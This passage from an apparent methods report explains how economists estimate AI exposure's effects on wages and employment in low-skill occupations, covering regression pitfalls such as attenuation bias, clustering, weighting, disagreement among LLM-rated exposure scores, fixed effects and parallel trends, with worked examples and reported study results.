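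They regressed the logarithm of the hourly wage on the logarithm of exposure, controlling for job content, industry, age, education, gender and race. A 1 percent increase in exposure was associated with a 0.5 percent higher wage, which they describe as statistically significant but minor. When they split exposure by type of use, a 1 percent increase was associated with a 2.3 percent lower wage for automation and a 2.5 percent higher wage for augmentation.

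These magnitudes are hard to believe as stated. If 1 percent more exposure went with 0.5 percent higher pay, an occupation with twice the exposure would pay about 41 percent more, which is not minor. Doubling automative use alone would go with a wage about 80 percent lower. The authors may have meant a much larger step in exposure than 1 percent. The text gives no standard errors or number of workers, so the signs are more useful than the sizes.

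The opposite signs on automative and augmentative use also need careful interpretation. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns note that occupations with a lot of one tend to have a lot of the other, and most lie close to the line where the two are equal. A regression with both measures therefore relies on the occupations where they differ to separate their coefficients. The ten occupations that lean furthest towards augmentation, which include software developers and university teachers, pay $55 an hour on average, compared with $33 for the ten that lean furthest towards automation and $37.62 for all occupations. Developers and university teachers were well paid long before Claude existed, and the controls may not capture all the reasons why.

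The working paper nonetheless says in places that automative exposure "reduces wages". Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* repeats the claim, although Equitable Growth's piece ends by calling the relationship ambiguous. The regression compares pay between occupations in a single year, 2024, so it can't show that wages fell. Because it covers all skill levels, it also can't show whether the same pattern holds among cashiers, cooks and clerks.

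### What happens when only low-skill jobs remain

When the sample includes all occupations, the slope mostly reflects how programmers and analysts differ from cleaners and cooks. Restricting the sample to Job Zones 1 and 2 makes the slope reflect how clerks and call-centre agents differ from cleaners and cooks. This comparison is fairer because the jobs require more similar preparation, which usually makes the skill term in the bias formula smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

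How researchers choose the low-skill jobs also affects the estimates. Solon, Haider and Wooldridge (2013) warn in *What Are We Weighting For?* that estimates go wrong when the chance of being in the sample depends on the outcome, even after controlling for the explanatory variables. A wage regression has this problem if low-skill jobs are defined by low pay.

Suppose two occupations with exposure of 0.1 pay $13 and $15, and two with exposure of 0.7 pay $17 and $23. The averages are $14 and $20, so the slope is $10 per unit of exposure. If a researcher keeps only jobs that pay less than $20, the $23 job drops out and the slope falls to $5. Selecting jobs by Job Zone avoids this problem because Job Zones depend on what a job requires, not directly on what it pays.

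Restricting the sample also makes the slope less certain. Researchers express this uncertainty as a standard error, which is roughly how far the coefficient would typically move if chance had produced different errors. In the simplest case, which Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, set out, it depends on how much the dots scatter around the line and how widely exposure varies:

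standard error of the slope = √[variance of the errors ÷ sum of (exposure − average exposure)²]

In the four-occupation example, the standard error is $1.41 and, with so few data points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about $3 to $15. If the scores were closer together, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with the same slope and scatter, the standard error would double to $2.83 and the interval would run from about −$3 to $21, which includes zero. Low-skill jobs are similar, since most of them have low scores, so an insignificant coefficient on exposure may only mean that their scores were too similar to give a precise estimate.

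### Errors in the exposure score

So far the example has treated exposure as known, but researchers only have estimates, and these contain errors. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* cautions that there is not yet enough evidence to check whether current scores are correct.

If the errors in measured exposure are random, they bias the coefficient towards zero, which economists call attenuation bias. They spread out the exposure scores, so the same wage differences seem to go with larger differences in exposure, and the fitted line is flatter.

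share of the coefficient that remains = variance of true exposure ÷ (variance of true exposure + variance of the error)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread. Suppose the error in the exposure scores has an SD of 0.10. If true exposure has an SD of 0.20, as it might across all jobs, the coefficient shrinks to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.01), or 80 percent, of its true size. If true exposure has an SD of 0.10, as it might among low-skill jobs, the coefficient shrinks to 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.01), or 50 percent. A true slope of $9 would be estimated as $7.20 across all jobs and $4.50 among low-skill jobs, even though the scores are equally accurate in both samples.

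Covariates make the attenuation from measurement error worse. The blog post *Classical Measurement Error* (2019) points out that the attenuation depends on the size of the error relative to the variation in measured exposure that the other covariates don't explain. In the wide sample, measured exposure has a variance of 0.05, of which 0.01 is error. If education and industry together explain half of the total, 0.025 remains, of which 0.01 is still error, so the coefficient shrinks to 60 percent of its true size. If the covariates explain 80 percent, only error remains and the coefficient shrinks to zero. Researchers add covariates to reduce omitted variable bias, but doing so may increase the bias from measurement error.

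All of this assumes that the errors are random. If a rater scores every clerical task too high, the error is systematic and can move the coefficient in either direction. The coefficient also depends on the scale of the scores. If a rater halves all four scores in the invented example, the slope doubles to $18, even though the jobs and wages are the same. Many researchers therefore report the difference in pay per standard deviation of exposure, or per step in the ranking, rather than per unit.

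Some researchers try to combine the scores instead of choosing one. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) combines five exposure measures into a corrected score for 682 occupations and provides a band for how far measurement error could still distort that score. A researcher can regress on the corrected score, widen the estimate in proportion to the band, and add the usual sampling uncertainty.

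### Weighting by employment

A regression with one dot per occupation gives home health and personal care aides, the largest American occupation, the same weight as an occupation with a few thousand jobs. Researchers can instead weight each dot by employment. In the invented example, if there are three times as many cashiers and office clerks as cleaners and call-centre agents, the weighted slope is $10 instead of $9.

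Both the equal-weighted and employment-weighted estimates are valid. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of AI exposure and working conditions, uses both and explains that equal weights describe the distribution of occupations, while employment weights give more influence to occupations with more jobs. An employment-weighted regression is appropriate for studying how pay varies across the jobs people hold. With equal weights, a few small clerical occupations could drive the result.

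Researchers also often justify weighting on the grounds that averages from large groups are less noisy. Solon and colleagues show that this argument can fail. Some of the error in an occupation's average wage comes from which workers the survey happened to reach, and that part shrinks as the sample grows. The rest comes from anything that affects the whole occupation, such as a new union contract, and a larger sample doesn't reduce it.

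variance of the average = variance shared by the occupation + variance between workers ÷ number of workers sampled

Suppose the shared variance is 1 and the variance between workers is 25. The variance of an occupation's average is then 1 + 25/25 = 2 with 25 workers in the sample, and 1 + 25/2,500 = 1.01 with 2,500 workers. The larger occupation's average is about twice as precise, but weighting by sample size gives it a hundred times the influence. In a study of divorce laws across American states, Solon and colleagues found that the unweighted estimates for the first eight years after a change in the law had standard errors only about half as large as the weighted estimates did.

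Solon and colleagues recommend reporting both the weighted and unweighted estimates, because a large gap between them can indicate that the regression has the wrong form. For example, AI might raise pay in shops and lower it in call centres, and a single slope would hide these opposite effects. Weighting by employment would not generally recover the average effect across workers, because occupations with extreme exposure scores have more influence on the slope. Solon and colleagues advise estimating the separate effects instead.

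### Thousands of workers, a few dozen occupations

Many studies use individual wages from the CPS or a similar survey, which gives them thousands of observations. But every cashier in the data has the same exposure score. If something specific to the occupation makes cashiers earn more than the regression predicts, it raises the error for all of them, so each additional cashier adds little information about how wages vary with exposure. The ordinary formula for standard errors treats workers' errors as independent, so it gives standard errors that are too small.

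Cameron and Miller give a useful approximation for this case, in which exposure is identical within each occupation:

inflation of the variance = 1 + correlation of errors within an occupation × (workers per occupation − 1)

Suppose a sample has 10,000 low-skill workers, 100 in each of 100 occupations, and the errors of workers in the same occupation have a correlation of 0.03. The variance of the estimate is then 1 + 0.03 × 99, or about 4, times what the ordinary formula gives, so the true standard error is twice as large. The estimate is about as precise as one from 2,500 independent workers. Cameron and Miller also describe an example by Brent Moulton, who studied the earnings of 18,946 people in the CPS using explanatory variables measured for 49 states. The errors within a state had a correlation of 0.032, but the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the ordinary ones.

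The usual remedy is to cluster the standard errors, which means calculating them so that errors can be related within a group. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the choice of group should depend on how the treatment was assigned. AI exposure is determined by occupation, so researchers should normally cluster by occupation.

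But clustering needs many groups. Cameron and Miller say that the minimum can range from 20 to 50, depending on the data, and that with fewer groups the confidence intervals are still too narrow. Studies of low-skill jobs can easily fall in this range. Edlich and Slok's estimate for service occupations, for example, uses only about 22 occupations.

### When raters disagree

Clustering accounts for uncertainty about wages but not about the exposure scores. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three leading language models rate identical tasks under the most common instructions. The average exposure score differed by a factor of 3.6 between models. When they used the ratings in the same regressions on changes over time, the size of the coefficient for individual workers varied by a factor of 2.4. A county-level estimate ranged from significantly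 negative to insignificantly positive depending on the model.

In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Golo Henseke and five colleagues carry this disagreement through to the final estimate. They had nine models from three companies estimate how likely it was that generative AI could cut the time needed for a task by at least a quarter. The models rated 44 common work tasks in each of 25 British occupational groups, 1,100 combinations in all. The researchers weighted the ratings by how important workers said each task was in their own jobs.

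The models disagreed wildly about levels. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 was below 0.1 percent with one model and 38 percent with another. They agreed much better about the order of jobs, with correlations between their rankings of 0.74 to 0.92. Henseke and colleagues therefore replaced each score with its percentile, so that a model that rates everything low gives the same result as one that rates everything high, as long as the order is the same. They then ran each regression nine times, once per model, and combined the results:

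total variance = average sampling variance + 10/9 × variance of the nine coefficients

The sampling variance comes from which workers or adverts happen to be in the data. The variance of the nine coefficients comes from the choice of model, and the factor 10/9 adjusts for having only nine coefficients.

They first applied this to the hourly pay of 279,709 employees in 89 occupational groups between 2017 and early 2026, in a regression on changes over time. After 2022, pay fell by 2.0 log points in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure relative to those at the 25th. The nine models estimated falls of 1.8 to 2.3 log points, and their disagreement made up only about 5 percent of the total variance. But the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations was already narrowing before ChatGPT, and was 2.7 log points wider in 2017–19 than in 2022. The result is therefore robust to the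 choice of model, but it is not evidence of an effect of AI.

The OLS estimate mostly compares manual and service work with office and professional work, so it provides little evidence about differences among low-skill jobs. Among the occupations in the pay data, moving up by one interquartile range means going from about the 29th percentile of exposure to about the 81st. Skilled trades, personal services and sales average the 29th percentile, while the group that includes machine operatives, elementary jobs and customer service averages the 14th.

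The choice of model made far more difference in a second regression, on online job adverts. At first, all nine models produced similar estimates, with new adverts falling by 13.7 log points on average in more exposed occupations after 2022. But people can often do exposed jobs from home, and exposure and suitability for remote work had a correlation of 0.82 across occupations. Once the researchers allowed adverts for jobs suited to remote work to follow their own path over time, the combined estimate became a rise of 9.4 log points with a standard error of 6.9, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Seven models produced significant increases of up to 16.7 log points, and two produced small decreases.

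A correlation of 0.82 means that remote work accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure. The models agreed on most of that part, and the rest was largely their disagreement. That disagreement made up 98 percent of the total variance, so a researcher who used only one model could have published either a precisely estimated increase or no change.

That 98 percent is probably somewhat too high. Henseke and colleagues clustered the advert regressions by occupation and local area together, although exposure varies only by occupation. By the reasoning of Abadie and colleagues, clustering by occupation would be more appropriate and would probably have increased the sampling variance. The nine coefficients would still differ by the same amount, so the result would depend just as much on the choice of model.

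Running more models can't reveal a mistake they all share. If every model underrates what AI can do in a kitchen because its training text covers offices better, the nine scores will agree and their combined standard error will be small, even though all nine are too low.

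## What do fixed effects remove, and what do they leave in?

In the invented example, call-centre agents earned $5 an hour more than cleaners in 2022, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Researchers who have several years of data can remove gaps like this one by comparing each occupation with itself at an earlier date. They usually do so with the two-way fixed effects model:

log outcome = occupation effect + year effect + β × (exposure × after 2022) + error

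The outcome is an occupation's employment or average wage in a given year, and "after 2022" equals 0 through 2022 and 1 from 2023 on. The fixed effects are intercepts, one for each occupation and one for each year, which OLS estimates along with β. Economists call this design difference-in-differences because β measures how the change in more exposed occupations differs from the change in less exposed ones.

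Many researchers run the model on individual-level data. In *Who Uses AI?* (2026), for example, the main outcome is whether a person has a job. The regression includes state fixed effects and demographic controls, and the post-period is 2023 and 2024.

### What each effect absorbs

The occupation effect removes everything about an occupation that stays the same throughout the period, such as the training it requires or how unpleasant it is. Researchers don't have to measure these things or even know what they are, which is the main advantage of a fixed effect over a covariate. The year effect removes whatever shifts the outcome equally in every occupation, such as general inflation.

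Exposure by itself also drops out. With occupation effects in the model, OLS uses only the differences between each year's value and the occupation's own average. Cleaners score 0.1 in every year, so their difference is always zero. The "after 2022" indicator drops out too, because it has the same value for every job in a given year. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) makes both points about its own regression. Only the product of exposure and the indicator remains. It is 0 for every job until 2022, and from 2023 it is 0.1 for cleaners and 0.7 for call-centre agents.

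A national measure of AI has the same problem as the "after" indicator. Suppose 5 percent of firms used AI in 2022 and 20 percent in 2025. Every occupation gets the same two numbers, so a regression with year effects can't separate the effect of national adoption on low-skill pay from the year effects. Without year effects, the coefficient on adoption would also pick up inflation and everything else that changed pay between the two years.

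*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) uses a hiring-based index of AI activity to study nine broad occupational groups in several countries. Its regression has a separate effect for each country in each year, which absorbs any national shock that affects all jobs equally. These effects would also absorb a national index on its own, so the paper multiplies the index by each group's exposure to AI. The fixed effects don't remove shocks that affect some kinds of work more than others. Part of the index depends on hiring in general, and clerical work responds differently to the business cycle, so a downturn could produce the same coefficient as AI. The coefficient was negative with all five versions of exposure, yet in the same data employment had grown faster in the more exposed groups both before and after the dividing date.

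Occupation fixed effects don't remove an exposure score that changes over time. In one of its two designs, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* gives each occupation, in each quarter, its score for the most advanced stage of AI in wide use at work by then. The coefficient describes how an occupation's outcome differs between quarters of higher and lower exposure, after removing the economy-wide change. But because every occupation's score rises on the same dates, the estimate depends on comparing jobs whose scores rose a lot with jobs whose scores rose a little. Anything else that affected those two groups differently after 2023 can also affect the estimate.

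### The invented example in changes

With only two years of data, the model becomes simpler. Writing it out for 2025 and for 2022 and subtracting one from the other cancels the occupation effect:

change in log outcome = change in year effect + β × exposure + change in error

A researcher can therefore regress wage growth on exposure. The table continues the invented example, with growth in percent because percentages are easier to follow than logarithms.

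| Occupation | Exposure | Wage growth, 2019–2022 | Wage growth, 2022–2025 | Hourly wage, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaners | 0.1 | 16% | 20% | $16.80 |
| Cashiers | 0.3 | 14% | 18% | $17.70 |
| Office clerks | 0.5 | 12% | 14% | $20.52 |
| Call-centre agents | 0.7 | 10% | 12% | $21.28 |
| Slope per unit of exposure | | −10 points | −14 points | $8.13 |

For wage growth from 2022 to 2025, the same calculation as for wage levels gives a slope of −2.8 ÷ 0.20, or −14 points. Each additional 0.1 of exposure goes with 1.4 points less growth over the three years.

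The slope of hourly wages on exposure was still positive in 2025, at $8.13, down from $9 in 2022. Across the same four occupations, pay tends to be higher in more exposed jobs, but pay growth tends to be lower. The difference in growth is more relevant to AI, since the difference in pay levels mostly existed beforehand.

But the slope of −14 isn't an estimate of AI's effect either, because wages were already growing more slowly in the exposed jobs from 2019 to 2022, when hardly anyone used generative AI at work. The slope in those years was −10, so it has changed by only −4 since.

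### Parallel trends and placebo tests

Reading β as an effect of AI requires the parallel trends assumption that, without AI, more and less exposed occupations would have changed by the same amount. In the example, they were changing by different amounts before AI arrived. A researcher who subtracts the earlier slope must instead assume that the old difference would have continued unchanged.

There are good reasons to doubt that too. If cleaners and cashiers got large raises before 2022 because employers were short of staff after the pandemic closures, and the shortage then eased, the difference would have shrunk without AI. AI's share of the −14 could then be much more negative than −4. If rising minimum wages were speeding up pay growth in the lowest-paid jobs, the difference would have widened anyway and AI's share could be zero. The wage data are consistent with both explanations.

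Running the regression on 2019–2022 is a placebo test, because the technology couldn't yet have had an effect. A slope well away from zero means that something else is making pay in exposed and unexposed jobs diverge. Researchers with more years of data often use an event study, which replaces the single "after 2022" term with a separate coefficient for each year, measured against a reference year such as 2022. If trends were parallel, the coefficients for earlier years should be close to zero, and researchers usually test them jointly.

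In the invented example, the event-study coefficients are about +9 log points in 2019, 0 in 2022 and −12 in 2025. They fall throughout, whereas if AI were the only cause they would stay flat until 2022 and then drop. Adding earlier years to the basic model makes the problem worse. With only 2022 and 2025, β is −12 log points. With 2019 included, the model compares 2025 with the average of the two earlier years, and β becomes −16.5 even though the change from 2022 to 2025 is the same.

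Henseke and colleagues found such a pattern in British pay, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report some diverging trends in American payrolls before ChatGPT. A test in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* also rejects parallel trends, mainly because of 2020 and 2021.

The pandemic is a particular problem for studies of low-skill work. Dominski, Boes and Lee calculate that unemployment in the spring of 2020 rose by about 16 percentage points in the quarter of occupations with the smallest rise in exposure and by about 5 in the quarter with the largest. Any comparison that starts in 2020 would show the first group recovering strongly, which could look like damage to exposed jobs in a regression. Their three-year placebo therefore starts before the pandemic and ends before ChatGPT, comparing each calendar quarter from late 2021 to the autumn of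 2022 with the same quarter three years earlier.

Passing a placebo test is only weak reassurance when the estimate is imprecise, as it often is when the sample includes only a few low-skill occupations. Suppose the placebo slope is −10 with a standard error of 7. The 95 percent interval runs from about −24 to +4, so the slope is not statistically significant, but the interval also contains −14, the entire slope after 2022.

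Levy Yeyati and colleagues study how much an extra year of schooling adds to pay, so they need the return to schooling, not average pay, to have followed parallel trends. They compare the most exposed quarter of occupations, which includes lawyers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes waiters, truck drivers and construction labourers. Many low-skill workers therefore appear only as the comparison group, and the results describe what happened to exposed professionals relative to them.

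### Exposure is a scale, not a switch

Difference-in-differences is simplest when some groups get a treatment and others don't, but exposure scores are continuous and hardly any occupation scores exactly zero. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that the usual regression slope can then be hard to interpret, even with only two time periods.

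Suppose that pay trends would be parallel without AI, and that AI lowers pay by 2 percent among office clerks, who score 0.5 for exposure, and by 8 percent among call-centre agents, who score 0.7. The agents lose 6 percentage points more with 0.2 more exposure, so the regression slope between the two jobs is −30 points per unit. But if AI could do as much of the clerks' work as the agents', raising the clerks' score to 0.7, the clerks might lose only 3 percent, perhaps because their employers also need someone at the front desk. The extra 0.2 of exposure would then lower their pay by 1 point, or 5 points per unit, and the regression would overstate the effect of more exposure on clerks by a factor of six.

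Researchers can read the slope as the effect of more exposure only if they also assume strong parallel trends. Under this assumption, if occupations had a different level of exposure, they would have responded, on average across scores, as the occupations at that level did. *Early life exposure to measles and later-life outcomes* (2023), a vaccine study with the same design, explains that researchers mostly can't test this, since nobody observes how a group would have responded to a level it never had. Placebo tests don't help, because they only use years in which no group had the treatment.

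### Finer fixed effects

If office and kitchen jobs were following different trends, a researcher can include a separate effect for each broad occupational group in each year. In the invented example, cleaners and cashiers could form an in-person group, and clerks and call-centre agents an office group. The regression would then compare cleaners only with cashiers, and clerks only with call-centre agents.

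Within each pair, the job with 0.2 more exposure had 2 points less wage growth from 2022 to 2025, so the slope is −10. The slope within each pair was also −10 from 2019 to 2022, so the extra −4 disappears. All of the −4 came from the difference between the groups, since wage growth sped up by 4 points in both in-person jobs and by 2 points in both office jobs.

Group effects improve the estimate if the groups diverged for reasons unrelated to AI, such as minimum wage rises that favoured in-person jobs. But if AI held back pay in all office jobs about equally, adding them removes the effect the researcher wanted to find. Group effects also change the question from whether office jobs fared differently from in-person jobs to whether more exposed jobs fared differently from similar but less exposed ones.

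Finer fixed effects also remove variation in exposure. In the example, they remove four-fifths of it, as the sum of squared differences falls from 0.20 to 0.04. In real data, Dominski, Boes and Lee find that three quarters of the employment-weighted variance in their exposure change lies between the 22 major occupational groups of the American classification. Fixed effects for those groups would leave a quarter, which would double the standard error if the scatter of the outcome stayed the same. The scatter usually shrinks as well, so the loss of precision may be smaller. Dominski, Boes and Lee drop one major group at a time to see whether the result depends on it, but don't add these effects.

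The rise in AI exposure varies very little within some low-skill groups. Dishwashers and dining room attendants, for example, are in the same major group, and their increases differ by only 0.4 points, about a thirtieth of a standard deviation across all occupations. A regression limited to such jobs could hardly detect an effect of AI even if there were one.

Group effects, like covariates, also worsen the attenuation caused by random errors in the scores. With the variances used earlier for all jobs, group effects that removed three quarters of the variation would shrink the coefficient to roughly 20 percent of its true size, because errors specific to single occupations mostly remain. A small coefficient after adding group effects may mean that the original estimate was an artefact, or that the remaining variation in the scores is mostly measurement error.

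Fixed effects for each industry in each year likewise remove a slump in consumer spending that hits all retail jobs, and leave a comparison between, say, cashiers and stock clerks within retail. They also remove any effect of AI that spreads through a whole industry. If contract call centres lose business to chatbots and cut agents, supervisors and cleaners alike, the industry effect absorbs the job losses.

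Firm-by-month effects go further and compare workers at the same employer in the same month. Earlier versions of the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues led with an estimate of this kind, a relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs of 13 percent in data to July 2025 and 16 percent in data to September 2025. The comparison removes the effect of any firm-wide shock, such as higher interest rates, that affects exposed and unexposed staff equally. But firms whose workers all have similar exposure, such as cleaning contractors, contribute little or nothing to the estimate. These include call centres staffed almost entirely by agents, where AI might replace more low-skill workers than anywhere else.

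The August 2026 version leads instead with the simple difference in employment growth. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had improved how they match job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupation codes. The raw patterns stayed similar, but *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* acknowledges that estimates accounting for firm-wide changes in hiring became more sensitive to specification choices. Estimates that depend on small differences within firms are also more affected by errors in coding those differences.

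Finer fixed effects can enlarge an estimate as well as shrink it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues find that the return to schooling fell in exposed occupations after ChatGPT's release, and the estimated fall becomes larger and more precise when they add occupation effects. They then compare people with more and less schooling in the same occupation, instead of lawyers with waiters.

### A coefficient that moves: German wages, 2012 to 2019

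A German study shows how an estimate changes as researchers add controls. In *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation*, Özgul, Fregin and colleagues (2024) followed more than three million full-time workers from 2012 to 2019, before generative AI. They measured exposure with Webb's patent-based score and regressed the change in each worker's log daily wage on it. They had no data on hourly wages, so a change in hours could look like a change in hourly pay.

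Each row of the table keeps the controls of the row above, except where noted. The coefficients show how much more wages grew over the seven years for each additional standard deviation of exposure, so 0.023 means 2.3 log points. Standard errors are in brackets. The last column shows the coefficient for unskilled and semi-skilled jobs, which need no formal qualification or only short training. It comes from a version of the regression that lets the coefficient differ by skill level.

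| Column | Controls added | All jobs | Unskilled and semi-skilled jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker's wage in 2012 | 0.023 (0.005) | 0.047 (0.016) |
| 2 | Education, age, gender, part-time work, firm size | 0.011 (0.005) | 0.030 (0.017) |
| 3 | The firm's pay premium; exposure to robots and software | 0.018 (0.007) | 0.048 (0.017) |
| 4 | Region and industry effects; an indicator for sales and administrative jobs | 0.022 (0.005) | 0.034 (0.011) |
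| 5 | Effects for broad occupations, replacing the sales and administrative indicator | 0.023 (0.003) | 0.016 (0.009) |

The coefficient for all jobs halves in column 2. In the most exposed quarter of the data, 27 percent of workers have a university degree and 77 percent are men, compared with 14 and 44 percent in the least exposed quarter. Graduates' wages grew faster in this period, so the coefficient in the first regression included some of that growth as well as any effect of AI exposure.

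The coefficient rises again in column 3, which adds controls for robot and software exposure and for the firm's pay premium. In separate regressions, wages grew more slowly in jobs exposed to robots and software, by 4.3 and 1.9 log points per standard deviation respectively. If many of the same jobs are also exposed to AI by Webb's score, leaving out robots and software would pull the AI coefficient down. But because column 3 also adds the pay premium, we can't tell how much of the rise comes from each change.

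Across columns 4 and 5, the estimate returns to its column 1 value. Because the outcome is the change in wages, the fixed effects in column 5 allow each broad occupation its own rate of wage growth, so the regression compares narrower jobs within each broad occupation. The estimates in columns 1 and 5 match by coincidence, since the two regressions make different comparisons.

The estimate for low-skill jobs is not robust, although Özgul and colleagues describe the overall estimate as fairly robust. The low-skill coefficient falls from 0.048 in column 3 to 0.016 in column 5, where it is less than twice its standard error, so a 95 percent interval includes zero. Among men in these jobs it falls to 0.004. Most of the apparent wage gain from exposure in unskilled work came from wage differences between broad kinds of work.

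The regression by skill level also casts doubt on the result for all jobs. With column 5's controls, its coefficients for skilled, complex and highly complex jobs work out at about 0.002, 0.010 and 0.006. The coefficients for all four skill levels are therefore below the overall 0.023. This regression also controls for the skill a job requires and how routine its tasks are, so some of the 0.023 probably reflects differences in skill and routineness.

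The timing is also suspicious. With column 5's controls, the coefficient was already 0.010 for wage growth from 2012 to 2013, and it rose to 0.023 by 2019. AI was only starting to spread in Germany, so its effect should have been small at first and grown later.

The control for the 2012 wage may explain some of this. Two workers might both have earned €100 a day in 2012, one in an occupation that normally pays €110 and the other in one that normally pays €90. If both earn their occupation's normal pay in 2013, the first gains 10 percent and the second loses 10 percent. Exposure rises with pay in these data, so among workers with the same starting wage, those in more exposed jobs would tend to show faster growth even if AI had no effect. Most of that difference would appear in the first year. The occupation effects in column 5 would reduce the problem but not remove it, because normal pay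 also differs within broad occupations.

### The same problem without any change over time

Researchers can also add group effects to data from a single point in time. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, Siyi Yu combined 21 O\*NET ratings into one score for how hazardous, dirty and repetitive each job is, then regressed it on exposure across 754 occupations. One standard deviation more exposure on the Eloundou measure goes with a score 0.674 standard deviations lower, meaning better conditions. Adding an effect for each of the 22 major occupation groups reduces the difference to 0.350, so almost half of the original slope came from comparing families of jobs, such as construction and office work. On Felten's measure, the difference falls from 0.793 to 0.528.

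Yu then added covariates for the 736 occupations with complete data. The Eloundou coefficient shrank from −0.343 to −0.093 after controlling for physical demands such as climbing, kneeling and standing. Adding required preparation and wages left it at −0.095, with an interval from −0.214 to 0.023. The coefficient on Felten's measure was still clearly negative, at −0.186. The large change in the Eloundou coefficient is hard to interpret because physical demands overlap with the outcome. For example, a job that involves a lot of climbing will often rate high for work in high places, which is one of the 21 ratings.

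You can't also add occupation effects, because each occupation appears only once. The 754 intercepts would fit the 754 data points exactly and leave no variation for exposure to explain.

The regression controls for preparation with Job Zone indicators, which are fixed effects that limit comparisons to jobs in the same zone. Across the whole economy, they help to separate cleaners from accountants. They do much less for low-skill work, because Yu uses the August 2026 release of O\*NET, which combines Zones 1 and 2. In a regression limited to the combined zone, the indicators would be the same for every job, so they would remove nothing.

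## What has happened to employment in low-skill jobs exposed to AI?

Economists who compared employment with AI exposure before ChatGPT mostly found no relationship. In 2019, Felten, Raj and Seamans applied an early version of their ability-based score to American occupations and found that, on average, employment had changed no differently in those where AI had made the most progress. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2022) used online job adverts from 2010 to 2018 and found that workplaces whose tasks suited the AI of the time advertised for more AI specialists and fewer other staff, but any effect on employment in exposed occupations as a whole was too small to detect. Webb estimated how robots and software had affected employment in earlier decades, but only projected what AI might do.

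In the early study most relevant to low-skill work, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2021), Georgieff and Hyee extended the Felten score to 23 countries and looked at changes between 2012 and 2019. They found no clear relationship between exposure and employment overall. Among occupations with high computer use, employment grew faster in the more exposed ones. Among those with little computer use, there was some evidence that average working hours grew more slowly in the more exposed ones. One explanation they offer is that workers with weak digital skills gain less from AI.

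Before 2020, AI could classify images and transcribe speech, but it couldn't resolve a billing complaint. A finding that it had no effect on employment in that period is therefore weak evidence about call centre jobs in 2026.

### Low-skill jobs in general

Most low-skill jobs have little AI exposure, so overall employment in them is a poor guide to AI's effects. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee rank occupations by how much their exposure has risen since before ChatGPT. In 2023, 61 percent of workers in the quarter of occupations with the smallest rise had no more than a high school diploma, compared with 15 percent in the quarter with the largest rise.

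| Change from first half of 2023 to first half of 2026 | Smallest rise in exposure | All occupations | Largest rise in exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment (log points) | +1.3 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| Full-time employment (log points) | −1.4 | −0.3 | +1.3 |
| Part-time employment (log points) | +9.8 | +6.9 | −3.6 |
| Unemployment rate (percentage points) | +0.7 | +0.6 | +0.8 |

Total employment hardly differs between the most and least exposed groups. But the least exposed jobs gained roughly 750,000 part-time workers and lost about 350,000 full-time ones, so all their growth was part-time. Their unemployment rate was already 5.4 percent in 2023, compared with 2.3 percent in the most exposed quarter, and both rates have since risen by about the same amount. Low-skill workers are facing a weaker job market even in jobs with little exposure to AI.

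The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* similarly finds that unemployment has risen over three years among both young graduates and young workers without a degree, although the second group is much less likely to work in exposed occupations. The institute concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market. That is a reasonable inference about the overall rise in unemployment, but it doesn't rule out losses in a few exposed occupations. Most young people without degrees work elsewhere, so such losses would barely change the group's unemployment rate.

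### A three-year comparison of occupations

Dominski, Boes and Lee isolate the exposed jobs with a regression on changes in employment. For each of 451 occupations, they compare CPS employment in each of the first two quarters of 2026 with the same quarter of 2023, which removes seasonal swings such as summer hiring in restaurants.

three-year change in log employment = quarter effect + β × rise in exposure + workforce composition in 2023 + error

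The composition term has twelve variables, including the shares of women, young workers and graduates, so that employment can follow a different path in occupations with a young workforce, for example. The regression gives more weight to larger occupations. The coefficient β is the difference in employment growth for each additional standard deviation (about 12 points) in the rise in exposure.

The starting date is a weakness because the researchers themselves date wide use of chatbots at work to March 2023, the middle of the base period. If some employers had already cut jobs by then, the comparison would miss those cuts.

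The table gives the main estimate and the estimates for narrower groups of workers. In each row, the outcome is the number of workers from that group in an occupation.

| Workers | Change in employment per standard deviation (log points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.89 | 1.45 |
| Without a bachelor's degree | −5.29 | 1.67 |
| Without a degree, under 30 | −9.80 | 2.58 |
| Without a degree, 30 to 49 | −3.08 | 2.32 |
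| Without a degree, 50 to 64 | −1.32 | 2.32 |
| With a degree, under 30 | −2.87 | 3.46 |
| With a degree, 30 to 49 | +4.49 | 2.13 |
| With a degree, 50 to 64 | +3.05 | 2.99 |

For all workers, the 95 percent interval runs from about −4.7 to +1.0, so the data are consistent with a moderate decline or with none. As a placebo test, the same regression on years before ChatGPT gives +0.49 with a standard error of 1.25, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, as expected.

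The estimates for workers without degrees are clearly negative. Among those under 30, one standard deviation more exposure goes with about 9 percent less employment growth. Exposure rose by 50 points for customer service representatives and 9 points for dishwashers, a difference of more than three standard deviations. If the relationship is linear, the number of young workers without degrees should have fallen by about 28 percent in customer service relative to dishwashing.

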